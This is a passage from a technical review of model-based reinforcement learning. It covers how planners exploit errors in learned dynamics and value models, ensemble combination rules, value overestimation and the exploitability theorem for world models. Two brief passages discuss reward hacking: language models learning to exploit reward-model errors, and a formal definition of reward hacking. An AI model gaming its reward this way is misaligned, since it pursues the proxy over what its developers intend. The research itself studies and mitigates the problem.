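| Minimum | 60 | 55 | A |
| Average minus its standard error | 61.3 | 58.7 | A |
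| Maximum | 64 | 95 | B |

One extreme prediction is enough to rank plan B first by average. The median ignores how extreme that prediction is, the minimum uses only the most pessimistic network, and the penalty lowers plan B's score because the networks disagree. All three protect the planner if the 95 is a mistake, but they also make it miss a good plan if the 95 is right and the other four networks have yet to learn what plan B can achieve.

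An agent can combine its dynamics models in one way for training and another for acting. GTP, the agent in *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), takes the median over its models when it computes training targets for the value function, and the maximum when it acts. Acting on the maximum leads the agent to try plans for which at least one model predicts a high return, and the outcome shows whether that model was right. On Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot, the full agent reached a return of 5,546. It reached 3,567 without the median in the targets, and only 1,998 with a single dynamics model. Replacing the maximum during acting slowed learning but lowered the final return only slightly, to 5,238. The standard errors over five runs were between about 200 and 490, so the evidence for using the median in the targets is much stronger than the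 evidence for acting on the maximum.

Unlike the average and the median, the minimum is too low by design. If the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum of two predictions is on average 0.56σ below their mean, and the minimum of ten is 1.54σ below. This can offset an upward bias that all the networks share, which averaging can't do. But the size of the correction depends on how much the networks disagree, not on how large the shared bias is. If ten value heads are all 15 points too high and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10, the minimum removes the bias almost exactly. If that standard deviation is only 2, the minimum removes about 3 points and leaves about 12.

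Taking the minimum of the ensemble's predictions can also shrink the gap without producing better plans. In the example of 64 equally good plans, the minimum of four independent predictions overrates the chosen plan by only about 5 points, compared with 12 for the average. The choice can't have improved, because every plan is worth the same. The gap is smaller because the minimum of four is about 10 points lower than the average to begin with. To compare planners that use different rules, an experimenter should therefore score all plans with the same estimate, such as the plain average, as well as in the simulator.

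Pessimism also builds up when an agent uses it in training targets. If the minimum lowers every target by δ, each update passes the reduction on to the next, and the learned values end up lower by

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100δ for γ = 0.99. Lowering each target by just 0.1 would take 10 points off the learned values. A uniform reduction wouldn't change any decisions, but the minimum falls most where the networks disagree most, so it also steers the agent away from unfamiliar states that may be good.

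*ENOTO* (2023) studied agents that first learn from recorded data and then continue learning by acting. Taking the minimum over all value functions kept training stable but was too conservative for the acting phase, so *ENOTO* compared milder rules. One of them takes the lower value from every possible pair of networks and averages the results. This keeps the reduction at 0.56σ regardless of ensemble size, while the minimum over the whole ensemble falls further with each added network.

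### Learning with two, four and eight dynamics models

Evers and colleagues tested the ensemble by adding it alone to BMPC, which normally has one dynamics model. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent reaches high episode scores sooner. Over five tasks, the area grew by 10% with two dynamics models, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Their own agent uses only four, to limit training time.

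These figures measure performance, not the gap. Nobody ran cross-scoring on the agents with two and eight models, so it is unknown whether their planned returns were more accurate. Adding dynamics models also changes what the other networks learn. Evers points out that the encoder has to produce latents that several models can work with, and this may make the latents more stable. The agent could then learn faster even if its planner exploited errors as much as before.

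The pattern of performance gains weakly suggests that averaging does more than reduce variance. At ρ = 0.5, the formula predicts that two, four and eight models reduce the standard deviation of the error by 13%, 21% and 25%, so each doubling helps less than the one before. The measured gains, however, grew by 10 to 12 percentage points with every doubling. This evidence is weak because performance need not rise in proportion to accuracy, and five tasks are too few to establish how the gains change with ensemble size.

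Whether Evers found a gain from the ensemble depended on how the runs were analysed. Evers first compared learning curves on four tasks, with six runs each, and found no clear benefit from the ensemble alone. Evers later summarised each run by the area under its curve and found significant gains that increased with the number of models. To find out where the gain comes from, one could train an agent with four dynamics models and compare its episode scores when the planner uses all four with its scores when the planner uses only one.

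### Penalizing disagreement

Evers and colleagues also tested a penalty for disagreement. It applies only to the refreshed plans that the policy network imitates and the robot never carries out. For these, the planner maximizes

$$J=\hat Q-\beta\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the average of the eight returns, $\hat\sigma$ is the square root of the variance estimate s²/8, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 10, the planner subtracts about 3.5 times the standard deviation among the eight returns. That is severe, though less so than it seems, because $\hat\sigma$ is too small.

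Evers and colleagues compared a penalty with β = 10 to no penalty on eight tasks, with eight training runs each. Four tasks came from the Control Suite and four from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, here with hands and 61 action dimensions. The penalty helped on three HumanoidBench tasks, in which the robot walks, sits or moves between poles. It didn't help on the fourth, crawling, or on any of the Control Suite tasks. They attribute the difference to early termination. The three tasks that benefited can end early, for example after a fall, while the other five always run to the end.

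Crawling is the most informative of these cases because it uses the same robot as the three tasks that benefited, so the number of joints alone can't explain why they did. Early termination is a plausible cause, since overrating a plan does more harm when the plan can end the episode and lose all later reward. But this explanation rests on a single task that separates the two factors, and Evers and colleagues say they haven't tested their rule on other benchmarks.

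The strength of the penalty also matters. On the humanoid walking task, β = 10 did best of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, and β = 30 still did better than no penalty (β = 0). In the thesis, larger coefficients made the dog run worse and had mixed effects on reacher-hard. Also applying the penalty while the robot acts brought no further improvement on four HumanoidBench tasks. Evers sees a reason to treat acting differently, since acting on an overrated plan at least yields data that correct the error.

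### The minimum over ten value functions

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the minimum more thoroughly. They added the three-step search of TD-MPC2 to MR.Q, an agent that learns a dynamics model but acts without search. This made MR.Q worse on most tasks, which they attribute to overestimation by its value functions. Their remedy, MRS.Q, takes the minimum over ten value functions, both in the training targets and at the end of each rollout during search. It has no ensemble of dynamics models, so the minimum makes only the value estimate more conservative.

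They then changed one element at a time and measured the effect on final performance, with five training runs per task. The full agent scored 1.54 on Gym, 0.81 on the Control Suite, 0.59 on HumanoidBench without hands and 0.58 with hands. Gym scores are relative to a standard algorithm, and the others are episode scores divided by 1,000.

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
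|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of two random members | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Mean instead of minimum during search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The last row tests averaging most directly, because it keeps the minimum in the training targets and changes only how the planner scores plans. When the planner used the mean, the agent lost about a fifth of its performance on Gym and a third on HumanoidBench with hands, but almost nothing on the Control Suite. Even with the minimum in the training targets, the planner could apparently still find plans that the average of ten value functions overrated.

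Increasing the number of value functions from two to ten helped a great deal on Gym and HumanoidBench, but increasing it from ten to twenty hardly mattered. This may be partly because, with independent errors, the minimum drops by 0.98σ between two and ten networks but only by another 0.33σ between ten and twenty. Chang and colleagues also modified TD-MPC2 to use the minimum over ten value functions, and its average performance rose by 0.02 to 0.11 across all four benchmarks, although the confidence interval for the gain on Gym included zero.

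Evers and colleagues compared single networks with the ensemble on four tasks, all from the Control Suite. This is the only benchmark where Chang and colleagues found that the minimum made no real difference, and they suggest that overestimation does less harm there because rewards are smooth and episodes do not end early. Averaging may therefore look more adequate on those four tasks than it would on HumanoidBench with hands.

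### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Every rule for combining predictions relies on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a method much like the short simulator rollout. They trained policies inside a learned model without an uncertainty penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They then loaded each state and action from the model's rollouts into the simulator and compared the predicted next state with the real one. They could do this because their models predict physical states, which a simulator can load, unlike a TD-MPC agent's latent states.

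On these exploitative rollouts, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true prediction error was 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.61 for the half-cheetah, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. When Lu and colleagues tested the models on recorded data from other policies, the half-cheetah's correlation was 0.82, so for that robot the standard deviation was less reliable where a policy had exploited the model. They also found no ensemble size that was best in general, since adding models improved the uncertainty estimate in some settings and made it worse in others.

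Shared errors are a natural explanation for such failures, since networks with the same architecture and data can easily develop them. A similar problem occurs in language models. Developers train a model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, and the model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it, because some errors occurred in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

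Separating the networks further might lower ρ in a TD-MPC agent too. Each dynamics model could train on its own resample of the data, as in PETS, and each value head could learn from its own target. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that fully separate value networks with independent targets clearly beat earlier methods on difficult maze tasks, while designs that save compute by sharing parts of a network across the ensemble could not match them. However, separate targets would remove some of the joint training that teaches Evers and colleagues' value heads to compensate for the errors of all four dynamics models.

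## What error does a three-step rollout leave unmeasured?

A three-step simulator rollout leaves the value head's error at the state where the rollout ends unmeasured. The simulator reference includes that error multiplied by $\gamma^H$, which is 0.970 when γ = 0.99 and H = 3. If the value head overestimates the return from that state by 50 points, the reference is 48.5 points too high, and the measured gap doesn't reveal this error.

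### Running the simulator for longer

An experimenter can reduce this error by letting the policy network continue in the simulator after the three planned actions and applying the value head later. If the real rewards cover K decisions, the reference includes the value head's error at the state where the rollout ends, multiplied by $\gamma^K$, which halves every 69 decisions.

| Decisions in the simulator | Share of the value head's error kept | Simulator steps for 512 plans | Noise, independent rewards | Noise, persistent differences |
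|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 3,072 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 10,240 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 51,200 | 0.56 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 204,800 | 0.70 | 8.7 |

The noise columns give the standard deviation of a single reference, in points, if each reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. When rewards vary independently from one decision to the next, the noise is

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2K}}{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

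If a run that starts badly stays bad throughout, as it might after a stumble, the noise is $0.1\,(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. Real rollouts probably fall between these cases. The Control Suite's physics is deterministic, so this noise comes only from the policy network's random sampling of actions. Using the network's mean action would remove the noise, but it would measure a slightly different policy from the one whose return the value head learns.

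In an average over 512 states, even a standard deviation of 8.7 points adds only 0.4 points to the standard error.

The extra computation is also modest. The longest rollouts in the table take about four times as many simulator steps as three of the four agents tested by Evers and colleagues had trained on. But the policy network is evaluated only once per decision, while *Dream-MPC* counts 9,216 evaluations of the world model for one of TD-MPC2's searches. With those settings, finding 512 plans takes 4.7 million world model evaluations, and continuing each plan to 200 decisions takes about 100,000 policy network evaluations.

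There is a better reason to keep the three-step reference, which is that it isolates the errors of the dynamics and reward models. A 200-decision reference would produce a gap that any of the learned networks could have caused. Computing both references separates the causes, because their difference estimates the value head's error:

$$G_{\text{sim}}^{(3)}-G_{\text{sim}}^{(K)}=\gamma^3\Big[V(z_3)-\sum_{u=3}^{K-1}\gamma^{u-3}r_u-\gamma^{K-3}V(z_K)\Big].$$

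The longer rollouts are needed from only a sample of states. If this difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across states, averaging it over 64 independent states gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

Each share in the table applies to the value head's error where that rollout ends, which can differ from its error after three steps. The value head may be accurate for a walker that has fallen and stays down. If the policy network reaches unfamiliar states, the error may be larger at step 200 than at step three. Only a rollout to the end of the episode almost eliminates the dependence on the value head, since the share after 500 decisions is 0.7%.

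### How large the error can be

Researchers have long checked value estimates against the returns of whole episodes. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver did this on Atari games in their 2016 paper on Double DQN. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger did it on simulated robots in their 2018 paper introducing TD3, an algorithm whose training targets use the lower of two value estimates. They averaged over states drawn from the replay buffer.

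Lin and colleagues applied the check to TD-MPC2 but began at the start of the task. They ran the policy network without the planner for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted returns and compared the average with the value head's prediction for the starting states. The errors below are averages over three training runs, and all are overestimates.

| Task | Action dimensions | Error | Estimate relative to the true return |
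|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-stand | 4 | 15% | 1.15 times |
| Dog-trot | 38 | 231% | 3.3 times |
| H1hand-slide | 61 | 746% | 8.5 times |
| H1hand-run | 61 | 2,159% | 22.6 times |

The h1hand tasks, which are the HumanoidBench tasks for a humanoid with hands, have such high percentage errors partly because the policy network earned so little. An overestimate of 20 points is a 20% error if the true return is 100, but a 1,000% error if it is 2. In separate tests on HumanoidBench, *Dream-MPC* found that TD-MPC2's policy network scored only 8 on the running task and 14 on the sliding task without the planner, compared with 136 and 237 with it.

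The starting states also matter. Lin and colleagues argue that overestimation is clearest at the start of an episode, because temporal-difference learning passes errors from later states back to earlier ones, where they accumulate. They also avoided replay-buffer states because those don't reflect the states the current policy network would visit. A three-step plan from a replay-buffer state ends somewhere in the middle of an episode, where the error could be smaller. We therefore can't use the percentages to judge how wrong the simulator references of Evers and colleagues were. The agent Evers and colleagues used also differs from TD-MPC2 in that its policy network imitates the planner.

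Even the smallest of these errors would be large compared with the effects that cross-scoring measures. On a return of 100, a 15% error is 15 points, while in the charts of Evers and colleagues, the predicted advantage of plans over the policy network's actions appears to be at most about 12 points. Much of this error would cancel when they compare plans with the policy network's actions, but it would remain in the gap between a plan's predicted return and its true return.

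### Why training doesn't remove it

Lin and colleagues argue that the planner in TD-MPC2 interferes with the correction of overestimates. An agent would be expected to correct them by acting on them and finding that the reward is missing.

1. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the replay buffer records what happens after the planner's actions.
2. The training target for the value head uses the policy network's action in the next state. The buffer may contain nothing like that action, so its estimated value may be far too high.
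3. The policy network learns to propose actions with high estimated values, which steers it towards the overrated ones.
4. The planner compares many sequences and often finds something better, so the robot never tries the overrated action.
5. The estimate stays too high, and each further update passes the error on to earlier states.

For example, suppose the walker takes a normal stride and earns a reward of 1. In the next state, the policy network proposes a lunge that would return 40, but the value head predicts 90. The target for the stride is then 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1 instead of 40.6. Meanwhile, the planner predicts that the lunge will end in a fall and chooses another stride. The error lasts longer when the planner is better at avoiding the lunge.

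Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six states, two of which end the episode. The agent knows all the rewards but has inaccurate values for the two final states, and it plans one step ahead. When it starts on the left, planning always leads it to the final state with a reward of 10. It never visits the other final state, so it never corrects that state's inflated value. When the agent later starts on the right, the inflated value leads it to the worse final state. An agent that followed the highest value without planning would have gone to the overrated state straight away and corrected the estimate.

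The mistake in this graph is also eventually corrected, once the agent starts on the right. Lin and colleagues expect correction to be much harder in practice because errors accumulate as the policy network and value head learn from each other. They support this with a bound on the difference between the planner's and the policy network's returns. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step horizon, the bound multiplies the previous difference by 66 and the value head's error by about 13,200, so a one-point error would allow a difference far greater than any possible return. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. It shows how the errors can compound but doesn't predict their size.

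The experiments are more informative. On h1hand-run, the overestimate grew almost linearly over two million training steps for an agent that planned one step ahead. For an agent that planned three steps ahead, it grew faster at first and then slowed. Lin and colleagues also tested a remedy by training TD-MPC2's policy network to stay close to the planner's recorded actions, which greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks. Because this change affects the mismatch between the planner and the policy network, the result supports their explanation. It doesn't rule out other contributing causes, because a better policy network also gets higher returns, which makes the same error in points a smaller percentage.

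A policy network that imitates the planner can still lag behind it. Chang and colleagues compared the actions that planners and policy networks chose every 1,000 steps during training. The planner's choices changed much more than the policy networks' choices, so a network that imitates the planner has to keep adjusting to new choices.

### Failure with exact dynamics

An uncorrected value error can make an agent fail even when its dynamics model has no errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed this for offline reinforcement learning. The agents in the study train a dynamics model on recorded data, start short rollouts from recorded states, and use the rollouts to train a policy network and a value function. Most methods of this kind penalize rollouts where the dynamics model is uncertain, on the assumption that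 its errors are the main danger.

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's exact dynamics and changed nothing else. The table gives the scores of MOBILE, the strongest earlier method, before and after the replacement. A score of 100 means expert performance, and the columns are data sets of different quality.

| Robot | Medium | Mixed | Medium and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
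| Half-cheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

With exact dynamics, performance mostly held up on half-cheetah but collapsed on every Walker2d data set and on two of the three Hopper data sets. The collapse came from the loss of the uncertainty penalty, since exact dynamics leave no uncertainty to penalize. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalty had accidentally been suppressing a problem other than model error.

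Some states may be too far from the recorded data for any policy to reach before the last step of a rollout. Rollouts can end in these states but never continue from them, so training uses their values in the targets for the preceding states but never updates the values themselves. These values can be arbitrarily wrong, and the policy network learns to choose actions that lead to states whose values are too high. The targets then spread the error to other states, and the estimates grow without limit.

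Sims and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simple environment where the agent moves around a plane. The agent trained on exact ten-step rollouts, although a full episode lasts 30 steps. Its performance rose at first, then collapsed as the policy headed for positions it could reach only at the tenth step. Supplying the correct values at those positions, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. On the robot tasks, they also checked whether exploited rewards could explain the explosion in value. That would have required rewards of around $10^8$, but the rewards stayed below 10.

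A short simulator rollout would have missed this failure, because the measured gap is zero whenever the dynamics and reward models are exact.

Unlike these offline agents, the TD-MPC agents have some protection because they keep collecting experience. A state at the edge of the current data may later enter the buffer, and acting on overestimates can expose some of them. But BMPC computes its value targets from short model rollouts that start in stored states and follow the policy network. If such a rollout ends in a state unlike any that the planner visits, the value there may get little correction. BMPC could therefore have a milder form of the same problem, though Sims and colleagues did not test agents that keep acting while they learn.

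### Whose return the value head should predict

The true return of a plan depends on who controls the robot after the planned actions. Because the value head predicts the policy network's return while the planner controls the robot, Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, separate the value head's error into two parts. If $V^{\text{planner}}$ is the return from replanning at every decision, then

$$V-V^{\text{planner}}=\big[V-V^\pi\big]+\big[V^\pi-V^{\text{planner}}\big].$$

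The first bracket is the value head's error in estimating the policy network's return, which a three-step rollout does not measure. The second is the policy network's return minus the planner's. It is negative when the planner does better, and it would remain even if the value head were perfect.

A value can be too high by one standard and too low by the other. In the earlier worked example, the value head values the walker's end state at 52, and the policy network would earn 45 from there. If the planner would earn 55, the estimate is 7 points too high for the policy network and 3 points too low for the planner.

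Lin and colleagues used the policy network's return, as the definition of a plan's true return does. Chang and colleagues used the return of whatever controlled the robot. This was the policy network for MR.Q, which acts without search, and the planner for TD-MPC2, MRS.Q and a version of MR.Q with a planner. They measured the errors at the end of training, with ten runs per task. Adding the planner to MR.Q led to overestimation in nearly every environment. The planner improved performance only on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the overestimation was lowest.

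TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its errors were still high on dog-stand and on four Gym tasks. Training without the planner would have given better results on all five tasks. MRS.Q, which takes the minimum over ten value functions, had much smaller errors than MR.Q with a planner.

Where the planner outperforms the policy network, a value head that correctly predicts the policy network's return will fall below the planner's return, so exceeding the planner's return is a stricter test of overestimation. Where the planner does worse, even a correct value head will seem too high. As before, a poor return also inflates the percentages. An agent can therefore show a large percentage error partly because its planner performs badly, which makes it hard to tell whether the error caused the poor performance or resulted from it.

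Ye and Elsheikh also used the planner's return and measured the error at states throughout the episode. At each checkpoint, they recorded 50 states as the planner acted, one every 20 simulator steps. They reset the simulator to each state 50 times and let the planner continue to the end of the episode each time. They used the average of the 50 discounted returns as the true value. To calculate the error, they summed the absolute differences between prediction and return, then divided by the sum of the returns.

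The table shows their results on h1hand-run, with standard deviations over three training runs where available. BOOM, another successor to TD-MPC2, trains its policy network to make the planner's actions likely.

| Agent | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82.4% | 54.6% ± 21.4 | 75.9% ± 35.3 |
| BOOM | 69.3% ± 3.3 | 59.0% ± 13.9 | 29.4% ± 1.8 |
| DPMPC | 51% | 6.5% ± 2.6 | 6.8% ± 5.6 |

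BMPC's errors are the most relevant to Evers and colleagues' agent, which builds on BMPC. Imitating the planner evidently did not make BMPC's value head accurate on this task. On dog-run, however, its error settled at about 5%, so the error depends heavily on the task. All these checkpoints come much later in training than the ones used for cross-scoring, three of which were taken after only 50,000 steps. Value heads could be less accurate that early, as those of all three agents were at the first checkpoint on h1hand-run.

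Because the errors are absolute, they don't show whether BMPC's values were too high or too low. Taking absolute values also makes noise more harmful because it can't cancel out across states. If a single rollout's return has a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 50 rollouts has a standard deviation of 2.8, and even a perfect value head would appear to be wrong by about 2.3 points on average. With a single rollout per state, it would appear to be wrong by 16.

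Following the planner also takes far more computation than following the policy network. An episode of h1hand-run lasts up to 1,000 decisions, so 2,500 rollouts from states spread over a full episode could require about 1.25 million searches. These searches would take more than seven hours if run one after another at the 21 milliseconds per decision that *Dream-MPC* measured for TD-MPC2 on one graphics processor.

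Ye and Elsheikh attribute the errors of BMPC and BOOM to their policy networks, which describe the next action with a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian has a single peak, but a planner may find several good actions that are far apart. In one state of a pendulum task, the planner pushed as hard as possible in one direction in 52 of 100 trials and in the other direction in the remaining 48. Both choices earned nearly the same return, while actions in between earned the least. A Gaussian fitted to these choices would have its peak near the worst action. DPMPC instead uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action in small steps and can represent both alternatives.

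DPMPC's lower errors fit this explanation but don't establish it. Ye and Elsheikh report only the total error, not its two parts, so the improvement could also come from the value head predicting the policy network's returns more accurately. They trained versions of DPMPC with simpler policy networks but didn't report those versions' value errors. In *Dream-MPC*'s HumanoidBench tests, BMPC scored 139 on the running task with its planner and 91, about a third less, without it. If returns differed by a similar proportion in Ye and Elsheikh's experiment, a value head that predicted the policy network's returns exactly would still have had an error of around 35%. BMPC's errors of 55% to 82% would then also have to include a substantial error about the policy network's returns. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different training runs and vary widely.

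### Values that are too low

The value head can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* repeated Lin and colleagues' check on dog-run and found a smaller error, which changed from an overestimate early in training to an underestimate by the end. TD-MPC2 therefore does not always keep overestimating, even for a robot with many joints.

In a second experiment on dog-run, *Dream-MPC* tested the value heads on actions better than those their own agent had learned. It ran the policy network of a trained BMPC agent and compared the returns with the predictions of several value heads. The predictions from BMPC's own value heads were slightly too high but quite accurate for the best episodes. The value heads of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without a planner predicted nearly the same low value for every episode. Predictions from a normally trained TD-MPC2 agent were also too low, but much less so. *Dream-MPC*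 concludes that the agent trained without a planner had never seen the actions that lead to high returns, and that a planner's wider exploration partly corrects this.

Some of this underestimation may not be an error. TD-MPC2's value head predicts the return its own policy network would get after the current action, but the returns in the comparison came from BMPC's stronger policy network. If using TD-MPC2's policy network from the same state would soon lead to a fall, a low value is correct. Finding out how much of the difference is error would require running TD-MPC2's policy network from those states and measuring its returns.

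The planner tends to reject plans whose end states the value head actually underrates, so an experimenter rarely scores them. Disagreement among the value heads gives some warning of errors in either direction. For BMPC on dog-run, *Dream-MPC* reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between this disagreement and the absolute error in value, whether the policy network or MPPI controlled the robot. To find good plans that the planner overlooks, an experimenter has to run actions the planner would not choose, such as those of a stronger agent.

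## Does a smaller gap mean better decisions?

A smaller gap can come with worse decisions because the planner's choice depends on how the planned returns rank the plans, which the gap doesn't measure. The planner can overestimate every plan by 20 points and still choose the best one. But an error of one or two points can change its choice if the error differs between plans with similar returns.

### Level and order

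Suppose the walker's planner compares three plans with true returns of 60, 58 and 40. The table shows what would happen with three sets of learned networks.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice | Gap of the chosen plan | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 60 | 58 | 40 | | | |
| First networks | 80 | 78 | 60 | A | 20 | 0 |
| Second networks | 58 | 59 | 40 | B | 1 | 2 |
| Third networks | 38 | 36 | 40 | C | 0 | 20 |

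The first networks have by far the largest gap, yet they are the only ones that lead the planner to choose the best plan. The third networks predict the chosen plan's return exactly, so their gap is zero. But their predictions for the other two plans are too low, and the planner chooses a plan that returns 20 points less than the best one.

Adding 20 to every score doesn't affect MPPI's search either. Each weight is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{20\tau}$, which cancels when the planner computes the new mean and spread. Doubling every score would also preserve the plans' order, but it would concentrate the weights on the top plans, as if τ had doubled.

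The return lost by choosing the planner's favourite instead of the best candidate is called regret. As before, let w be the candidate with the highest planned return and b the one with the highest true return, and write $e_i=\hat v_i-v_i$ for the error in plan i's score. Then

$$v_b-v_w=(\hat v_b-\hat v_w)+(e_w-e_b)\;\le\;e_w-e_b,$$

because no candidate has a higher planned return than w. The gap is $e_w$ alone. Regret also depends on the error for a plan that the planner rejected, which an experimenter never sees by running only the chosen plan. With the third networks, $e_w$ is 0 and $e_b$ is −22, so the limit on the regret is 22.

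The size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether the plan is better than the policy network's choice either. In the earlier walker example, the plan's predicted return was 6.2 points higher than the policy network's, but its gap was 6.7 points larger, so the plan was slightly worse by the simulator reference. If its predicted advantage had been 20 points, the same gaps would have left the plan 13 points ahead.

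Even a uniform error in the value head can change how the planner ranks plans in tasks where episodes can end early. If the value head is 20 points too low everywhere, it lowers the score of every plan that keeps the robot upright, but not of a plan that ends the episode with a fall, because the planner adds no predicted value after the episode ends. Where the true remaining return is 15, the value head would predict −5, and the planner could choose a plan in which the robot falls.

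### Models that reverse the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a formal definition on order instead of level. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the dynamics M. Two dynamics M and M′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_M(\pi)>J_M(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{M'}(\pi')>J_{M'}(\pi).$$

If M is the real environment and M′ a learned model, an agent that compares these two policies in the model will pick the worse one.

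The main theorem states that almost every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which all policies have the same return. The theorem requires the set of policies to contain some policy and every policy that differs from it by small changes in the action probabilities. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitability, because those sets still meet this requirement.

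The proof uses the effect of small policy changes on the return under each model. If a change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the set, every small improvement under one model is also an improvement under the other. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies. The two models then rank every policy the same way, which is the first exception.

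The definition is modeled on one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a stand-in reward function and badly by the intended one. Their definition uses two reward functions instead of two dynamics models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real dynamics and constructing a function that rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. The reverse doesn't always work. If one function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right one, they rank the buttons differently. No change to the dynamics can produce that difference, because the state has no effect on the reward.

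The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Apart from degenerate cases, there is then always a different reward function that never reverses the intended order of the policies. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee does not hold for dynamics models.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show how often a planner chooses badly. The pair may differ by a tiny amount, or the search may never compare the two. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and MPPI scores only a few thousand fixed action sequences per decision, which is not a rich set in the theorem's sense.

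### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are often harmless, the paper also defines a weaker condition. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than ε under both. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. A reversal larger than ε is impossible if

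$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of one point, it is 11 steps, which allows a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler but slightly stricter rule, $1/(1-\gamma)<\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 steps. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so δ would have to be about 0.0001 to rule out a one-point reversal.

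A small environment shows that the limit can't be improved. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. The first action always keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while the second leaves it with probability 0.01. The model swaps the two actions, so each of its probabilities is off by at most 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the true return is 100 for always taking the first action and about 50 for always taking the second, but the model predicts the reverse.

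A short rollout would hardly detect this error. The agent would take the second action, and in 97% of three-step rollouts it would still be in the rewarding state, as the model predicted. If the value head had learned the model's mistake and valued that state at 100, the measured gap would average about 3 points, while the total gap and the regret would both be about 50.

The safe horizon is of little use for the TD-MPC agents. Like the simulation lemma, it counts a deterministic network's slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε steps. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether such a model ranks plans correctly.

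### Prediction error and the benefit of search

Chang and colleagues compared prediction error with the benefit of search by running TD-MPC2 and MR.Q with and without the same planner. Their unroll error is the absolute difference between the planned return and the discounted rewards of a full episode in the simulator, so it approximates the size of the total gap. The table lists six of their twelve Control Suite tasks, with the change in episode score from search.

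| Task | MR.Q: error | MR.Q: change from search | TD-MPC2: error | TD-MPC2: change from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Humanoid-walk | 14.9 | −291 | 40.6 | +273 |
| Hopper-stand | 3.1 | −28 | 33.9 | +236 |
| Dog-trot | 3.3 | −207 | 69.3 | +80 |
| Walker-run | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Dog-stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |

On humanoid-stand, TD-MPC2's error was ten times MR.Q's, yet search raised TD-MPC2's score and sharply lowered MR.Q's. On walker-run, the two errors were almost equal, but search again raised TD-MPC2's score and lowered MR.Q's. Search lowered MR.Q's score on all twelve tasks but lowered TD-MPC2's only on dog-stand, where TD-MPC2's error was among its smallest.

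Across the twelve TD-MPC2 results, the rank correlation between error and benefit is 0.73, so search tended to help more where the predictions were further off. Large errors presumably don't cause the benefit. The errors are measured in points rather than as a percentage of return, so they tend to be larger for agents that earn more. For MR.Q, the correlation is −0.39, which could easily be chance with twelve tasks.

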